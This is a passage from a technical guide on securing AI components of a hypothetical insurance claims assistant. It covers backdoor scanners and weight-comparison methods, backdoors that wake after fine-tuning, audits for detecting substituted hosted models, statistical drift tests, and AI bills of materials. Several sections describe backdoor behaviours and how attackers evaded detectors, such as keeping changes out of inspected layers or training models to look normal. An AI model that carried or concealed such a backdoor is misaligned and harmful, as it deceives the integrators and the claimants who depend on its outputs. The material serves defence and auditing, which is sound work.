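The extraction model is also awkward to scan because an invoice has only one total, so the correct answer is already predictable and a trigger can't make it much more so. A backdoor that multiplies totals by ten also wouldn't make the answers to different invoices alike. The integrator would have to replace the confirmation step with its own comparison of extracted fields, and nobody has measured how well the scanner works with that change. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the method works best on fixed responses and that the team hasn't tried it on models that also read images. The paper recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

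Other scanners don't fill the gap. BAIT won both language-model rounds of the US research programme TrojAI, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). It looks for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt. In a comparison run by Microsoft's own team on the 12 poisoned Llama models, BAIT detected 77% and Microsoft's scanner detected 83%. BAIT can't find a backdoor whose response varies, such as one that produces wrong invoice totals, because the totals differ from one invoice to the next.

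Knowing a backdoor's harmful behaviour in advance doesn't necessarily help testers find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and tried to find a trigger based on meaning, such as a message implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Some poisoned models have no trigger, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for triggers is useless against them. Ordinary testing can work better on these models. If the extraction model misreads most invoices from one repair firm, the integrator will see this when it breaks down its test results by firm, provided the test set includes enough of that firm's invoices.

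### Comparing a derivative with its base

The extraction model is easier to check for backdoors than a model trained from scratch, because the integrator can get the base model it was built from. If the base model is clean, any backdoor the third party added must be in the difference between the two.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared several ways of reading the difference between a derivative model and its base. Some methods subtract the base's weights from the derivative's, while others run ordinary text through both models and compare their internal activity or predictions. Each method translates the largest differences into a ranked list of tokens. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The best method used the weights and placed a revealing token in its top ten in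 11 of 12 settings. All 12 settings used variants of a single model with four billion parameters.

Petrowitsch and colleagues say that this score is for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors, because they knew which words to look for. An integrator would get ten words from each list and have to judge whether any were suspicious. It isn't clear which word would reveal a backdoor that adds a zero to a total. The team also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Using these controls, they found that two apparent detections were false, so an integrator that compares a model only with its base could mistake a harmless fine-tune for a backdoor.

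They then tried to hide the backdoors. Training the model to act like its base on ordinary text defeated the comparisons of activity and predictions, but barely affected the best weight method. Rearranging the weights, or changing only some of them, had the opposite effect. Running one method of each kind should therefore catch an attacker who uses only one of these tricks.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a way to find the trigger itself from the weights, without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary. This measure is nearly useless alone, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model rank the tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares the suspect model with about five clean fine-tunes of the same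 base and looks for tokens that stand out only in the suspect. On ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 cases.

Attackers who knew about the method beat it. One kept the changes out of the layers that the method reads and disguised the gap. The method then found 0 of 16, though the disguise sometimes destroyed the backdoor. Another trained the model to score normally on Khilar's measure, after which the method found 0 of 2 and the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar settled the procedure before building some of the test models and reported the failures in full, so the 14 of 14 is probably a fair result for attackers who don't know about the method. However, both models were much smaller than the extraction model. An earlier study that Khilar cites, on a different way of detecting backdoors from weights, found that accuracy fell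 from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to not far above chance at seven billion.

Haselhorst and colleagues worked with larger models, mostly around seven billion parameters, and their method doesn't need the exact base model. They take any trusted public model and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't trigger the backdoor, so the copy learns only the ordinary behaviour. They then run a wide range of other prompts through both models and list those on which the two differ most. For eight planted backdoors, the top ten groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.74, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.02 or less. An attacker who tried to keep the suspect model's activity close to the public model's could not hide the backdoor without weakening it, but the team tested only that kind of evasion.

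This method works best when some of the test prompts resemble the trigger. If the trigger is a topic, an integrator might include related prompts by chance, but this is less likely if the trigger is a random reference code. The method also produces a ranking with no pass mark.

Tanveer's scanner gives a verdict, but only a finding that a model is backdoored is useful. It labelled four of five altered models as backdoored, but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

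| Method | What the integrator needs | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's leak-based scanner | The model's files | 36 of 41 found, no alarms on 13 clean models | One trigger and one response in the main test |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison | The exact base | A telling token in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Someone has to recognise the token, and rearranged weights hide it |
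| Khilar's trigger reading | The exact base and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 16 and 0 of 2 against attackers who prepared for it |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' copied activity | Any trusted public model and about 10,000 prompts | Related prompts ranked far above chance for eight backdoors | Needs test prompts that resemble the trigger |
| Tanveer's scanner | The model's files, ideally also the base | 4 of 5 found | Labels every clean model "suspicious" |

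Even better scanners may never rule out every backdoor. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that someone who builds certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights. Khilar also cites an argument that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are easier to recover. The extraction model's maker could have used either method.

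### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

A backdoor can also stay inactive until the integrator trains the model further. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning is the trigger. Such a model could pass every behavioural test when downloaded and misbehave only after the integrator fine-tuned it on in-house documents. The backdoors in the experiments above were already working when the researchers tested them, so those detection rates don't apply here.

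The integrator should therefore repeat its tests on the exact file it will deploy, after every fine-tune and every conversion to a smaller format. It should also compare the new file's answers with those of the version it was made from, using documents unrelated to the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Portuguese invoices, for example, should not change the model's answers about English ones.

The integrator also can't count on fine-tuning to clean a suspect model. Microsoft notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors in earlier work by Anthropic. Finding the part of the model that recognises the trigger doesn't solve the problem either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the response. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored every weight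 that the method had examined to its original value. An integrator that finds a backdoor should replace the model rather than try to repair it.

### Accept, restrict, replace or retrain

For the claims assistant, the integrator can work through the extraction model in this order:

1. Identify the base model and download it from its original developer. If nobody can say what the base was, skip the comparisons and look for another model.
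2. Run the 3,000 labelled invoices and break down the errors by repair firm, language and document type. Then run the single-token sweep.
3. Run Microsoft's method with a confirmation step that compares extracted fields, then one comparison that reads weights and one that reads activity or predictions. This could take a specialist a week or two.
4. Put every candidate trigger on 20 invoices and see whether any name, date or amount changes. Do the same with a few harmless strings of similar length, since odd text can confuse a clean model too.
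5. Choose from the table below.

| What the integrator knows | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| A candidate reliably changes a field and the harmless strings don't | Replace the model, keep the file as evidence, tell the hub, and stop using anything else from the same maker |
| Nothing found, and a wrong field would only cause repeated work | Accept |
| Nothing found, a wrong field could lead to a payment, and no substitute is ready | Restrict: no payment may depend on this model's reading alone |
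| Nothing found, a wrong field could lead to a payment, and a trusted base is available | Retrain from the base, and restrict the old model until the new one is ready |

The extraction model belongs in the last row. Inflated figures could lead to payments, anyone can submit an invoice, and the person who fine-tuned the model may no longer answer e-mail. Clean scans lower suspicion somewhat, but they could miss the kind of backdoor most profitable to an attacker. If a reputable maker had supplied the training invoices and a signed training record, the integrator could reasonably keep the model under restriction for longer.

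Retraining may take less work than investigating the model. Labelling 5,000 invoices at two minutes each takes 167 hours, and 5,000 might be enough for a model that already reads well. Khilar's method needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. If the integrator trained those on its own invoices, it would already have five replacements for the model it was investigating. An integrator short of time could run the quick tests, skip the comparisons and start labelling.

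A retrained model still carries risk. The original developer's training data could also have contained 250 bad documents, and the integrator has no earlier version to compare the base with. A base from a developer that many companies use and test is still likely to be safer than one person's upload. The integrator's own collection also contains invoices from strangers, some of whom may be dishonest. A dishonest sender can print an odd code on an invoice, but the model learns a wrong total from it only if the label is also wrong. The integrator's staff should therefore write the labels by reading the documents, not by copying the old model's output.

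## Checking which model a hosted service is running

The checks on downloaded files don't work for the claims assistant's hosted language model, because the integrator never holds its weights. The integrator can only send text and compare the replies with those from a trusted copy of the model, or with earlier replies from the service. It names a model in each API request, but the host could run a different one.

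### Why one name can give different answers

Some model names are aliases, which the developer moves to a new version when it releases one. An integrator can usually avoid being switched this way by requesting a dated version, the hosted equivalent of pinning. Even then, the host can quantize the model to save money, change the filters or hidden instructions around it, or move it to different chips. A reseller can also run a cheaper model and keep the savings.

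A change to a model's hidden instructions can suddenly alter how a product behaves, even if the model itself stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X were served the Grok model with altered instructions. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third.

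A host can also degrade a model by mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A customer who reached a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make a model discard the most likely next token.

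The effect depended on where a customer bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs affected neither platform.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the root causes and deployed mitigations (*Model output quality*, 2025). It published a full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

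### Comparing replies with a trusted copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor sends each of 25 prompts about ten times to both the suspect service and a trusted copy of the model, and collects replies of up to 50 tokens. Models choose words partly at random, so replies vary even when both services run the same model. The test therefore measures whether replies differ more between the two services than within each one. To check whether chance could explain the difference, a program can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

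In simulations with known alterations, such as quantization, the test had a median detection rate of 77%. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got worse results in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, where their version of the test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but a host that sent only one request in five to the quantized copy was no more likely to fail the test than an honest host.

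Newer tests use shorter replies. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick an option, such as a letter or a number, from a short list. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with stored counts from a trusted service. For the four models the team studied most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

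When Miao and colleagues kept the model but changed its instructions or sampling settings, some services failed every audit, so a failed audit doesn't prove that the host swapped the model. A host could also pass the audit by learning to recognise the five questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) makes the questions harder to recognise by asking for obscure facts that the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly. For example, a model might always give the same incorrect height for a little-known church tower, while other models give different heights. The auditor can keep generating new questions, so the host can't rely on a fixed list. The method caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms on 16 genuine services. In simulations, it caught 95% of hosts that used a substitute model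 for only 15% of requests. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that also avoids recognisable queries. The auditor has to run a genuine copy of the model locally, so the test can't be used on models whose developers don't publish the weights.

### Token probabilities and secure hardware

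Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Some hosts return the highest of these with the reply. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token back, and compare the average probabilities over time. They use averages because the probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, depending on which chip handles the request and which other requests it processes at the same time.

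This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for model equality testing. However, the method needs the service to return probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, did so. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI provided them in March 2025, but Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock did not.

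Attestation lets an integrator check which model is running without inferring it from the replies. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that the host's other software can't read or alter. The hardware takes a hash-like measurement of the software and weights it has loaded and signs the result. The integrator checks the signature and compares the measurement with one it trusts.

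Cai and colleagues tested hardware attestation with a small Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%. The bigger obstacle is that the host has to offer attestation and someone has to publish the correct measurement for comparison. The integrator also has to trust the chip maker, and the host still has physical control of the machine.

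| Test | Access the integrator needs | How a dishonest host could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model equality testing | Text replies, and a trusted copy or earlier replies | Substitute only some requests |
| Five choice questions | Text replies and a trusted service | Recognise the questions and send them to the genuine model |
| Obscure facts | The same | Recognise test questions that keep changing, which is harder |
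| Rank-based test | Text replies and a local copy of the weights | Use a substitute that behaves almost identically |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the host | Withhold them, or return genuine ones only to suspected tests |
| Attestation | The host's cooperation and a trusted measurement | Attest one machine and answer from another, unless the encrypted connection ends inside the attested one |

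### What audits of API providers found

| Audit | Services tested | Share that deviated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 services running Llama models, from nine companies | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, September to December 2025 | 24 services from three unofficial resellers | 11 (46%) failed identification, and 3 more (12.5%) differed substantially |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 28 services on six platforms | 7 (25%) |

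The percentages don't show a trend, because each team chose different services and used a different test. Gao and colleagues tested well-known hosts, including Amazon and Microsoft. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect a model's output. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

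*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied resellers that use their own accounts to sell access to models in regions where the developers don't offer it. In 11 of 24 checks, the service failed the paper's test for identifying models. The test wrongly failed 3% of services known to be honest, so false alarms can't explain that many failures. Cost-cutting can't explain every mismatch either, because four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same developer. An integrator with a contract with the developer or a large cloud company should expect fewer substitutions.

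Honest hosts also change their services. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services from ten hosts every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 services at Fireworks, a rate of about 2.2 per service per year. At Chutes, the rate was 0.8. Some of these changes may have been new chips or software that had no noticeable effect on quality.

### What outside tests can't settle

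An outside test can show that a service's replies have changed, but not why. Miao and colleagues note that their test can't distinguish a different model from an added search tool or other changes to the service. It also can't show which model handled requests outside the test, or whether the host meant to deceive anyone. Zhang and colleagues warn that a close enough imitation could pass both identity tests they used.

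An integrator that buys a closed model from its developer has no independent copy to compare the hosted model with. The integrator can detect changes since an earlier date, but it has to rely on the developer to say which model it had at the start.

A correctly identified model may still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identification test at all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The team suspects that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning time to save money. An integrator also needs to test the model on the task it will perform in the product.

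### Building a reference test set

A reference test set is a fixed collection of inputs that the integrator reruns to detect changes in a model's behaviour. For the hypothetical claims assistant, the set could contain 500 invented claims. The hosted model summarises each one, and a program checks that the summary gives the right date, amount and repair firm.

The claims should be invented, because real ones would expose personal data to the host every time they were sent. They should look like ordinary traffic and use the same account, prompt and settings as the product. Because routing can be sticky, the integrator should spread them over the day and start a new session for each. The set also needs some difficult claims, because if the model easily gets every item right, only a severe decline will affect the score.

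The integrator should keep every full reply, because a score doesn't show what went wrong. The integrator can also add a few dozen letters containing harmless hidden instructions and score them separately, since a change to the host's filters may affect those letters first.

A run with 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens per claim costs about $2.50 at the prices Miao and colleagues recorded for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026. Running it daily would cost about $910 a year.

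### Telling a real decline from chance

Suppose the model summarised 460 of the 500 claims correctly in the first run (92%) and 435 today (87%). If each run had used a different random set of claims, the integrator would divide the fall by its standard error, the typical size of a difference caused by chance:

z = (0.92 − 0.87) / √(0.895 × 0.105 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.6

0.895 is the average of the two scores, and 0.105 is the average share of wrong summaries. Chance produces a difference this large, in either direction, about 1% of the time. With only 100 claims per run, the same fall gives a z of about 1.2, which happens by chance about a quarter of the time. Detecting a one-point fall as clearly as this five-point one would take roughly 10,000 claims per run.

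That calculation allows for the possibility that today's claims happened to be harder. When the integrator reruns the same claims, this can't happen, so a paired test is better. It ignores every claim with the same result in both runs and counts only those that changed. Suppose 35 summaries went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. McNemar's test, the standard one for such pairs, gives:

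z = (35 − 10) / √(35 + 10) ≈ 3.7

Chance produces a result this extreme about once in 5,000 comparisons. Pairing helps less if the model's results vary a lot between runs. If a claim's result in the first run didn't help predict its result in the second, about 60 summaries would change from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, and z would be 2.6 again. A set of 100 claims is too small even with pairing. If seven summaries changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, chance alone would give a split at least that uneven 18% of the time.

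A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. Run daily, it will raise about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), and staff will soon ignore them. A better rule is to test at the 1% level, rerun the set the same day after an alarm, and act only if the second run also fails. That gives about four reruns a year when nothing has changed. If the errors in the two runs were independent, both would fail by chance about once in 27 years. The rule would still catch the five-point fall above on the first day about three times in four.

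The errors aren't fully independent, because both runs are compared with the same baseline. If the baseline run scored unusually high by chance, every later run will look worse. The integrator should therefore run the set ten times at the start, choose a run with a typical score as the baseline, and check how often the rule raises an alarm when applied to pairs of those ten runs.

Even a good reference set misses rare faults. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, about four of the 500 claims would have reached the wrong server, too few to notice even if all four summaries were wrong. At 16%, about 80 claims would have reached it, and the test could have detected the fault if 20 of their summaries had become wrong. To catch rarer faults, the integrator can track how often claims handlers correct the assistant's drafts, because the live product processes far more documents than the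 test set contains.

### Responding to a detected change

When both runs fail, the integrator can work through these steps:

1. Check its own recent changes, such as an edited prompt, a library update or a new version of the scoring program.
2. Send the same claims to the same model through another host. If only one host's results have fallen, the fault is probably in how that host runs the model. In August 2025, this could have shown that Claude was doing worse on Anthropic's own API than on Bedrock.
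3. Read the summaries that turned wrong. If 25 of them misread the same date format, a change to the prompt may fix the problem. If the errors have nothing in common, it probably won't.
4. Choose a response based on the possible harm. If a bad summary only costs a handler some time, the integrator can keep the model running and watch it. If one could lead to a wrong payment or letter, it should require human approval or switch to the fallback.
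5. Send the host the times, request identifiers and some replies from before and after the change, and ask what it changed. The notice clause in the contract may oblige it to answer. Anthropic reports that specific examples from users helped it isolate its bugs.
6. Replace the baseline only after a named person has accepted the new behaviour. If the integrator updates it automatically, the model can get a little worse each month without ever triggering an alarm.

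## Building the AI bill of materials for the whole product

The AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) brings together the integrator's facts about its components and records how the components depend on each other. By this stage, those facts are in several places. In the claims assistant, the extraction model's hash is in the internal registry, the host's retention period is in a contract, and the hosted model's baseline is with whoever runs the reference test set.

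### What SBOMs and model cards leave out

A software bill of materials (SBOM) could list the extraction model as a file with a version and a hash, but it normally has no fields for training data. A model card may describe that data, but it is prose about a single model. The card's publisher can't know which copy of the model the claims assistant runs, what instructions the integrator gives it or whether it can send e-mail.

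If an AI-BOM records which model came from which, a program can find the descendants of a backdoored base model in seconds. An integrator with only SBOMs could search for the exact file the developer announced, but would miss fine-tuned descendants, because fine-tuning changes the hash. If the integrator had only model cards, someone would have to open each one, which might not name the base model.

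An AI-BOM needs both model cards and an SBOM. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) treats model cards as an important source of information for the AI-BOM. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an AI-BOM must include or accompany a full SBOM. That SBOM should cover the software that connects the models to each other and to their tools.

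### The G7's seven clusters

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries and the European Commission published a list of minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. An integrator can cite the list in a contract using the French agency's official page, ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The list develops a concept paper, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

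The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group arranges 50 elements in seven clusters (Friedman and Leiserson count 48). None is mandatory. The table shows how an integrator such as the maker of the hypothetical claims assistant could divide the work:

| Cluster | Elements | What the integrator fills in itself | What it must obtain | What often stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the record, when, with which tool, in which format, and a signature | Nothing | The tool's version, if it has none |
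| System | 9 | Name, version, components, purpose, the path of the data | What each host does with the data | Changes inside a hosted service |
| Models | 13 | Hashes of downloaded files, identifiers, input and output settings | Producer, lineage, training method, limitations, licence | A hosted model's hash, and often its size and architecture |
| Datasets | 10 | Everything about its own training data, test sets and search index | Origin, sensitivity and licence of the suppliers' data | Hashes and statistics of the suppliers' data |
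| Infrastructure | 2 | Libraries, drivers and other software on its own servers | A hardware inventory from the server's maker or the cloud company | The host's chips and internal software |
| Security | 4 | Its own controls, certificates and address for reporting flaws | The same from suppliers, and their lists of known vulnerabilities | Controls that the host's audit report doesn't cover |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Its own security test results, uptime and response times | The host's uptime and test results | Resistance to attacks that nobody has tested |

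The system cluster should show that a claimant's letter goes from the insurer's mailbox to the extraction model, then to the language model's host, and that parts of it may end up in an e-mail. It should also link to the host's terms on logging and training.

In the models cluster, lineage belongs under "model description", including the predecessor of a fine-tuned model. The "model producer" element can hold several names, such as the company that first trained a model and another that fine-tuned it. For the extraction model, the integrator would name both the original developer and the third party.

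The performance cluster is harder to include in a signed inventory, because uptime changes every day. The integrator could include a link to its monitoring page and a dated figure from its latest security test, so that it doesn't have to reissue the record constantly or let the figures go stale.

The list also has gaps. It doesn't name prompts as components, although changing one sentence in the language model's instructions could alter every draft letter. It has no element for how much an AI system may do without approval, either. The G7 group discussed adding one but decided against it, partly because laws in different countries may treat autonomy differently. An integrator whose model can send e-mail should still record that permission.

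CyberScoop quotes CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as expecting the list to grow. An integrator should therefore note which edition it followed.

### How the list fits the July 2026 SBOM elements

CISA and 17 partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* in July 2026, replacing a US list from 2021. It has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author and timestamp. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies.

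CISA adds no elements for AI and refers readers to the G7 document. All 17 fields in CISA's list have a counterpart in the G7 document, ten in the metadata cluster and seven in the models cluster. An integrator that completes the G7 entry for a model has therefore already collected the data that CISA's list requires.

CISA wants only one producer for each component, while the G7 allows several for a model. The integrator can follow both by listing the base model and the derivative as separate components, each with one producer, and recording that the derivative descends from the base model. This also makes the base model searchable.

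CISA's list is stricter about depth. The 2021 version asked only for the components a product uses directly. The new one asks for their components too, and so on down, with no minimum number of levels. The aim is that a customer who hears about a flaw in a library can conclude that it isn't affected if the library isn't in the inventory. A list that stops at the first level can't support that conclusion. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires only the first level.)

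CISA lets an SBOM omit files that contain no code, though the SBOM may include configuration files that matter for security. An integrator could therefore leave out its prompts and chat templates and still follow the SBOM guidance, but it should include them for an AI product.

Both documents tell an integrator to write "unknown" for the hash of a model whose files it doesn't hold, and for a version number the producer hasn't supplied. CISA also distinguishes information the inventory's author doesn't have from information the author is withholding. If the host won't reveal the size of its language model, the integrator records the size as "unknown", ideally with the date the host declined to answer. If the integrator removes the text of its own prompts from the insurer's copy, it marks that field "withheld". CISA says authors should have a process for recipients to ask about withheld security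 information, and that recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential data is withheld.

A hosted model has no hash to record, so the integrator can instead enter the dated version it requests, the host, and the date and hash of the stored replies from its reference test set. These entries preserve evidence of how the service behaved when the integrator approved it, but they don't identify the weights.

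### Choosing between CycloneDX and SPDX

CISA names two widely used formats for SBOMs, and both can describe AI components. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* is the formal specification. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX. The table compares CycloneDX 1.7 with SPDX 3.0, the version that introduced profiles (sets of fields) for AI and datasets:

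| What to record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | A component type for models, with a structured model card inside the entry | An AI profile with fields for training, limitations, metrics and autonomy |
| Datasets | A component type for data, which a model card can refer to | A dataset profile with fields for collection, size, known bias and sensitivity |
| Hosted services | A separate list with provider, address and the data that flows in and out | No dedicated element, so the integrator has to describe the service as a package |
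| Relationships | Which component depends on which, and a separate ancestry for each | Named links, including "trained on", "tested on" and "descendant of" |
| Source of each fact | Citations that show who supplied a piece of data and when | Creator and date for each element |

CycloneDX is the easier choice for the claims assistant because the assistant's most sensitive component is a hosted service, and CycloneDX can show which data goes to that service. A company that mainly trains and fine-tunes its own models may prefer SPDX, because its "trained on" relationship is more precise than a general dependency. Converting a file from SPDX to CycloneDX could lose that detail, so the integrator should keep the original of any inventory a supplier sends.

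CISA advises organisations to accept any format that is widely used, machine-readable and compatible with others. It also warns against accepting new files in deprecated versions, so a contract should name a version as well as a format. CISA cites ISO/IEC 5962:2021 as the international standard for SPDX, but that standard predates the AI and dataset profiles. An integrator that requests a file by that number could receive one without them. CycloneDX may also change soon, because the project describes version 1.7 as a foundation for version 2.0.

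### A record for the claims assistant

The following example record assumes that the integrator has added two components to the product. One is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the extraction model for Portuguese invoices without changing the main file. The other is a guard model, a separate classifier that screens incoming letters for hidden instructions.

| Component | Version | How to recognise it | Connections | Known gaps |
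| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Dated name in each API request | Hash unknown, baseline replies from 2 November 2026 | Runs at the host, receives letters and prompts, can call both tools | Weights, size, training data, chips |
| Extraction model | Commit 7c1e04d | SHA-256 hash and the integrator's signature | Descends from the nine-billion-parameter base | Restricted: no payment on its reading alone |
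| Third party's training invoices | Unknown | Unknown | Used to train the extraction model | Maker didn't reply, last asked 3 November |
| Portuguese adapter | 3 | SHA-256 hash | Works only with this extraction model | None |
| Embedding model | Commit 90ab512 | SHA-256 hash | Produces the correspondence index | Part of the training data |
| Correspondence index | Nightly snapshot | Hash of each snapshot | Built from the insurer's letters with this embedding model | None |
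| Prompts and chat templates | Revision 41 | SHA-256 hash | Sent to the language and extraction models | Text withheld from the insurer's copy |
| File and e-mail tools | 2.6 | SHA-256 hash and a list of permissions | Called by the language model | None |
| Guard model | Commit e4470cd | SHA-256 hash | Reads letters before the language model does | Training data |
| Test sets | 3,000 labelled invoices, 500 invented claims | SHA-256 hashes | Used to test the extraction and language models | None |
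| Libraries, drivers and server software | Separate SBOM | Hash of that SBOM | Runs everything on the integrator's servers | None at the last check |

The "connections" column prevents mistakes that a plain list would allow. An adapter stores changes to one set of weights, so it may produce nonsense if the integrator replaces the extraction model but keeps the adapter. Different embedding models turn the same letter into different lists of numbers, so if the integrator upgrades the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the assistant will compare new numbers with old ones and may find the wrong letters. A program that reads these connections can stop the release until someone has updated both parts.

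The missing invoices have their own row because a gap recorded only in a comment is hard to search for. A dataset with the version "unknown" will show up whenever someone asks which products contain undocumented training data.

In CycloneDX, the extraction model's entry could look like this, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "bom-ref": "extraction-model",
  "name": "invoice-extractor-9b",
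  "version": "7c1e04d",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3fa9..." }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "base-9b" }
    ]
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "training-data",
      "value": "unknown, last asked 2026-11-03" },
    { "name": "restriction",
      "value": "no payment on this reading alone" }
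  ]
}
```

The "pedigree" field records the base model. The integrator added the two entries under "properties", where the format allows named values that it doesn't define. Another company's software will probably ignore these entries unless the two companies agree on their names.

The integrator should also give the model a standard identifier, such as a Package-URL, which combines the hub, account, model name and commit. Two companies that use the same identifier can match their records automatically, even if one calls the model "invoice reader" and the other "extractor". Friedman and Leiserson warn that it has proved harder than it sounds to name software consistently, so the hash remains a useful second check.

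The integrator has 132 entries to complete in the first record, with 13 for each of the five models in the table, ten for each of the four datasets and 27 in the other clusters. The adapter counts as a model, and the two test sets count as separate datasets. At ten minutes per entry, the work takes 22 hours, not counting time spent waiting for suppliers. A program can fill in many of the entries, such as hashes, dates and versions, and later editions should take far less time because most entries won't change.

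### What 97,940 generated records contained

Free tools can draft part of the record from a model's public page. OWASP's AIBOM Generator takes the name of a Hugging Face model, collects the model card, licence, settings and links, and writes a CycloneDX file. It also scores the file's completeness out of 100.

In July 2026, Erfan and colleagues reported what happened when they ran the tool on 97,940 models, all with more than 100 downloads. The mean score was 54.31, and the scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. The presence of individual fields varied much more:

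| Field | Records that contained it |
| --- | --- |
| Name, type, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to source code | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 14% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% (211 records) |

Almost every record had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text.

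The score is the sum of five categories, each weighted by its importance. For each category, the tool multiplies the share of fields present by the weight. The mean shares give this result:

| Category | Weight | Mean share present | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
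| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.00 |

The tool then deducts 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing, and 10% or 20% if several "critical" ones are. A 5% deduction from 57.00 gives 54.15, close to the published mean of 54.31, so the tool seems to have deducted 5% from nearly all the records.

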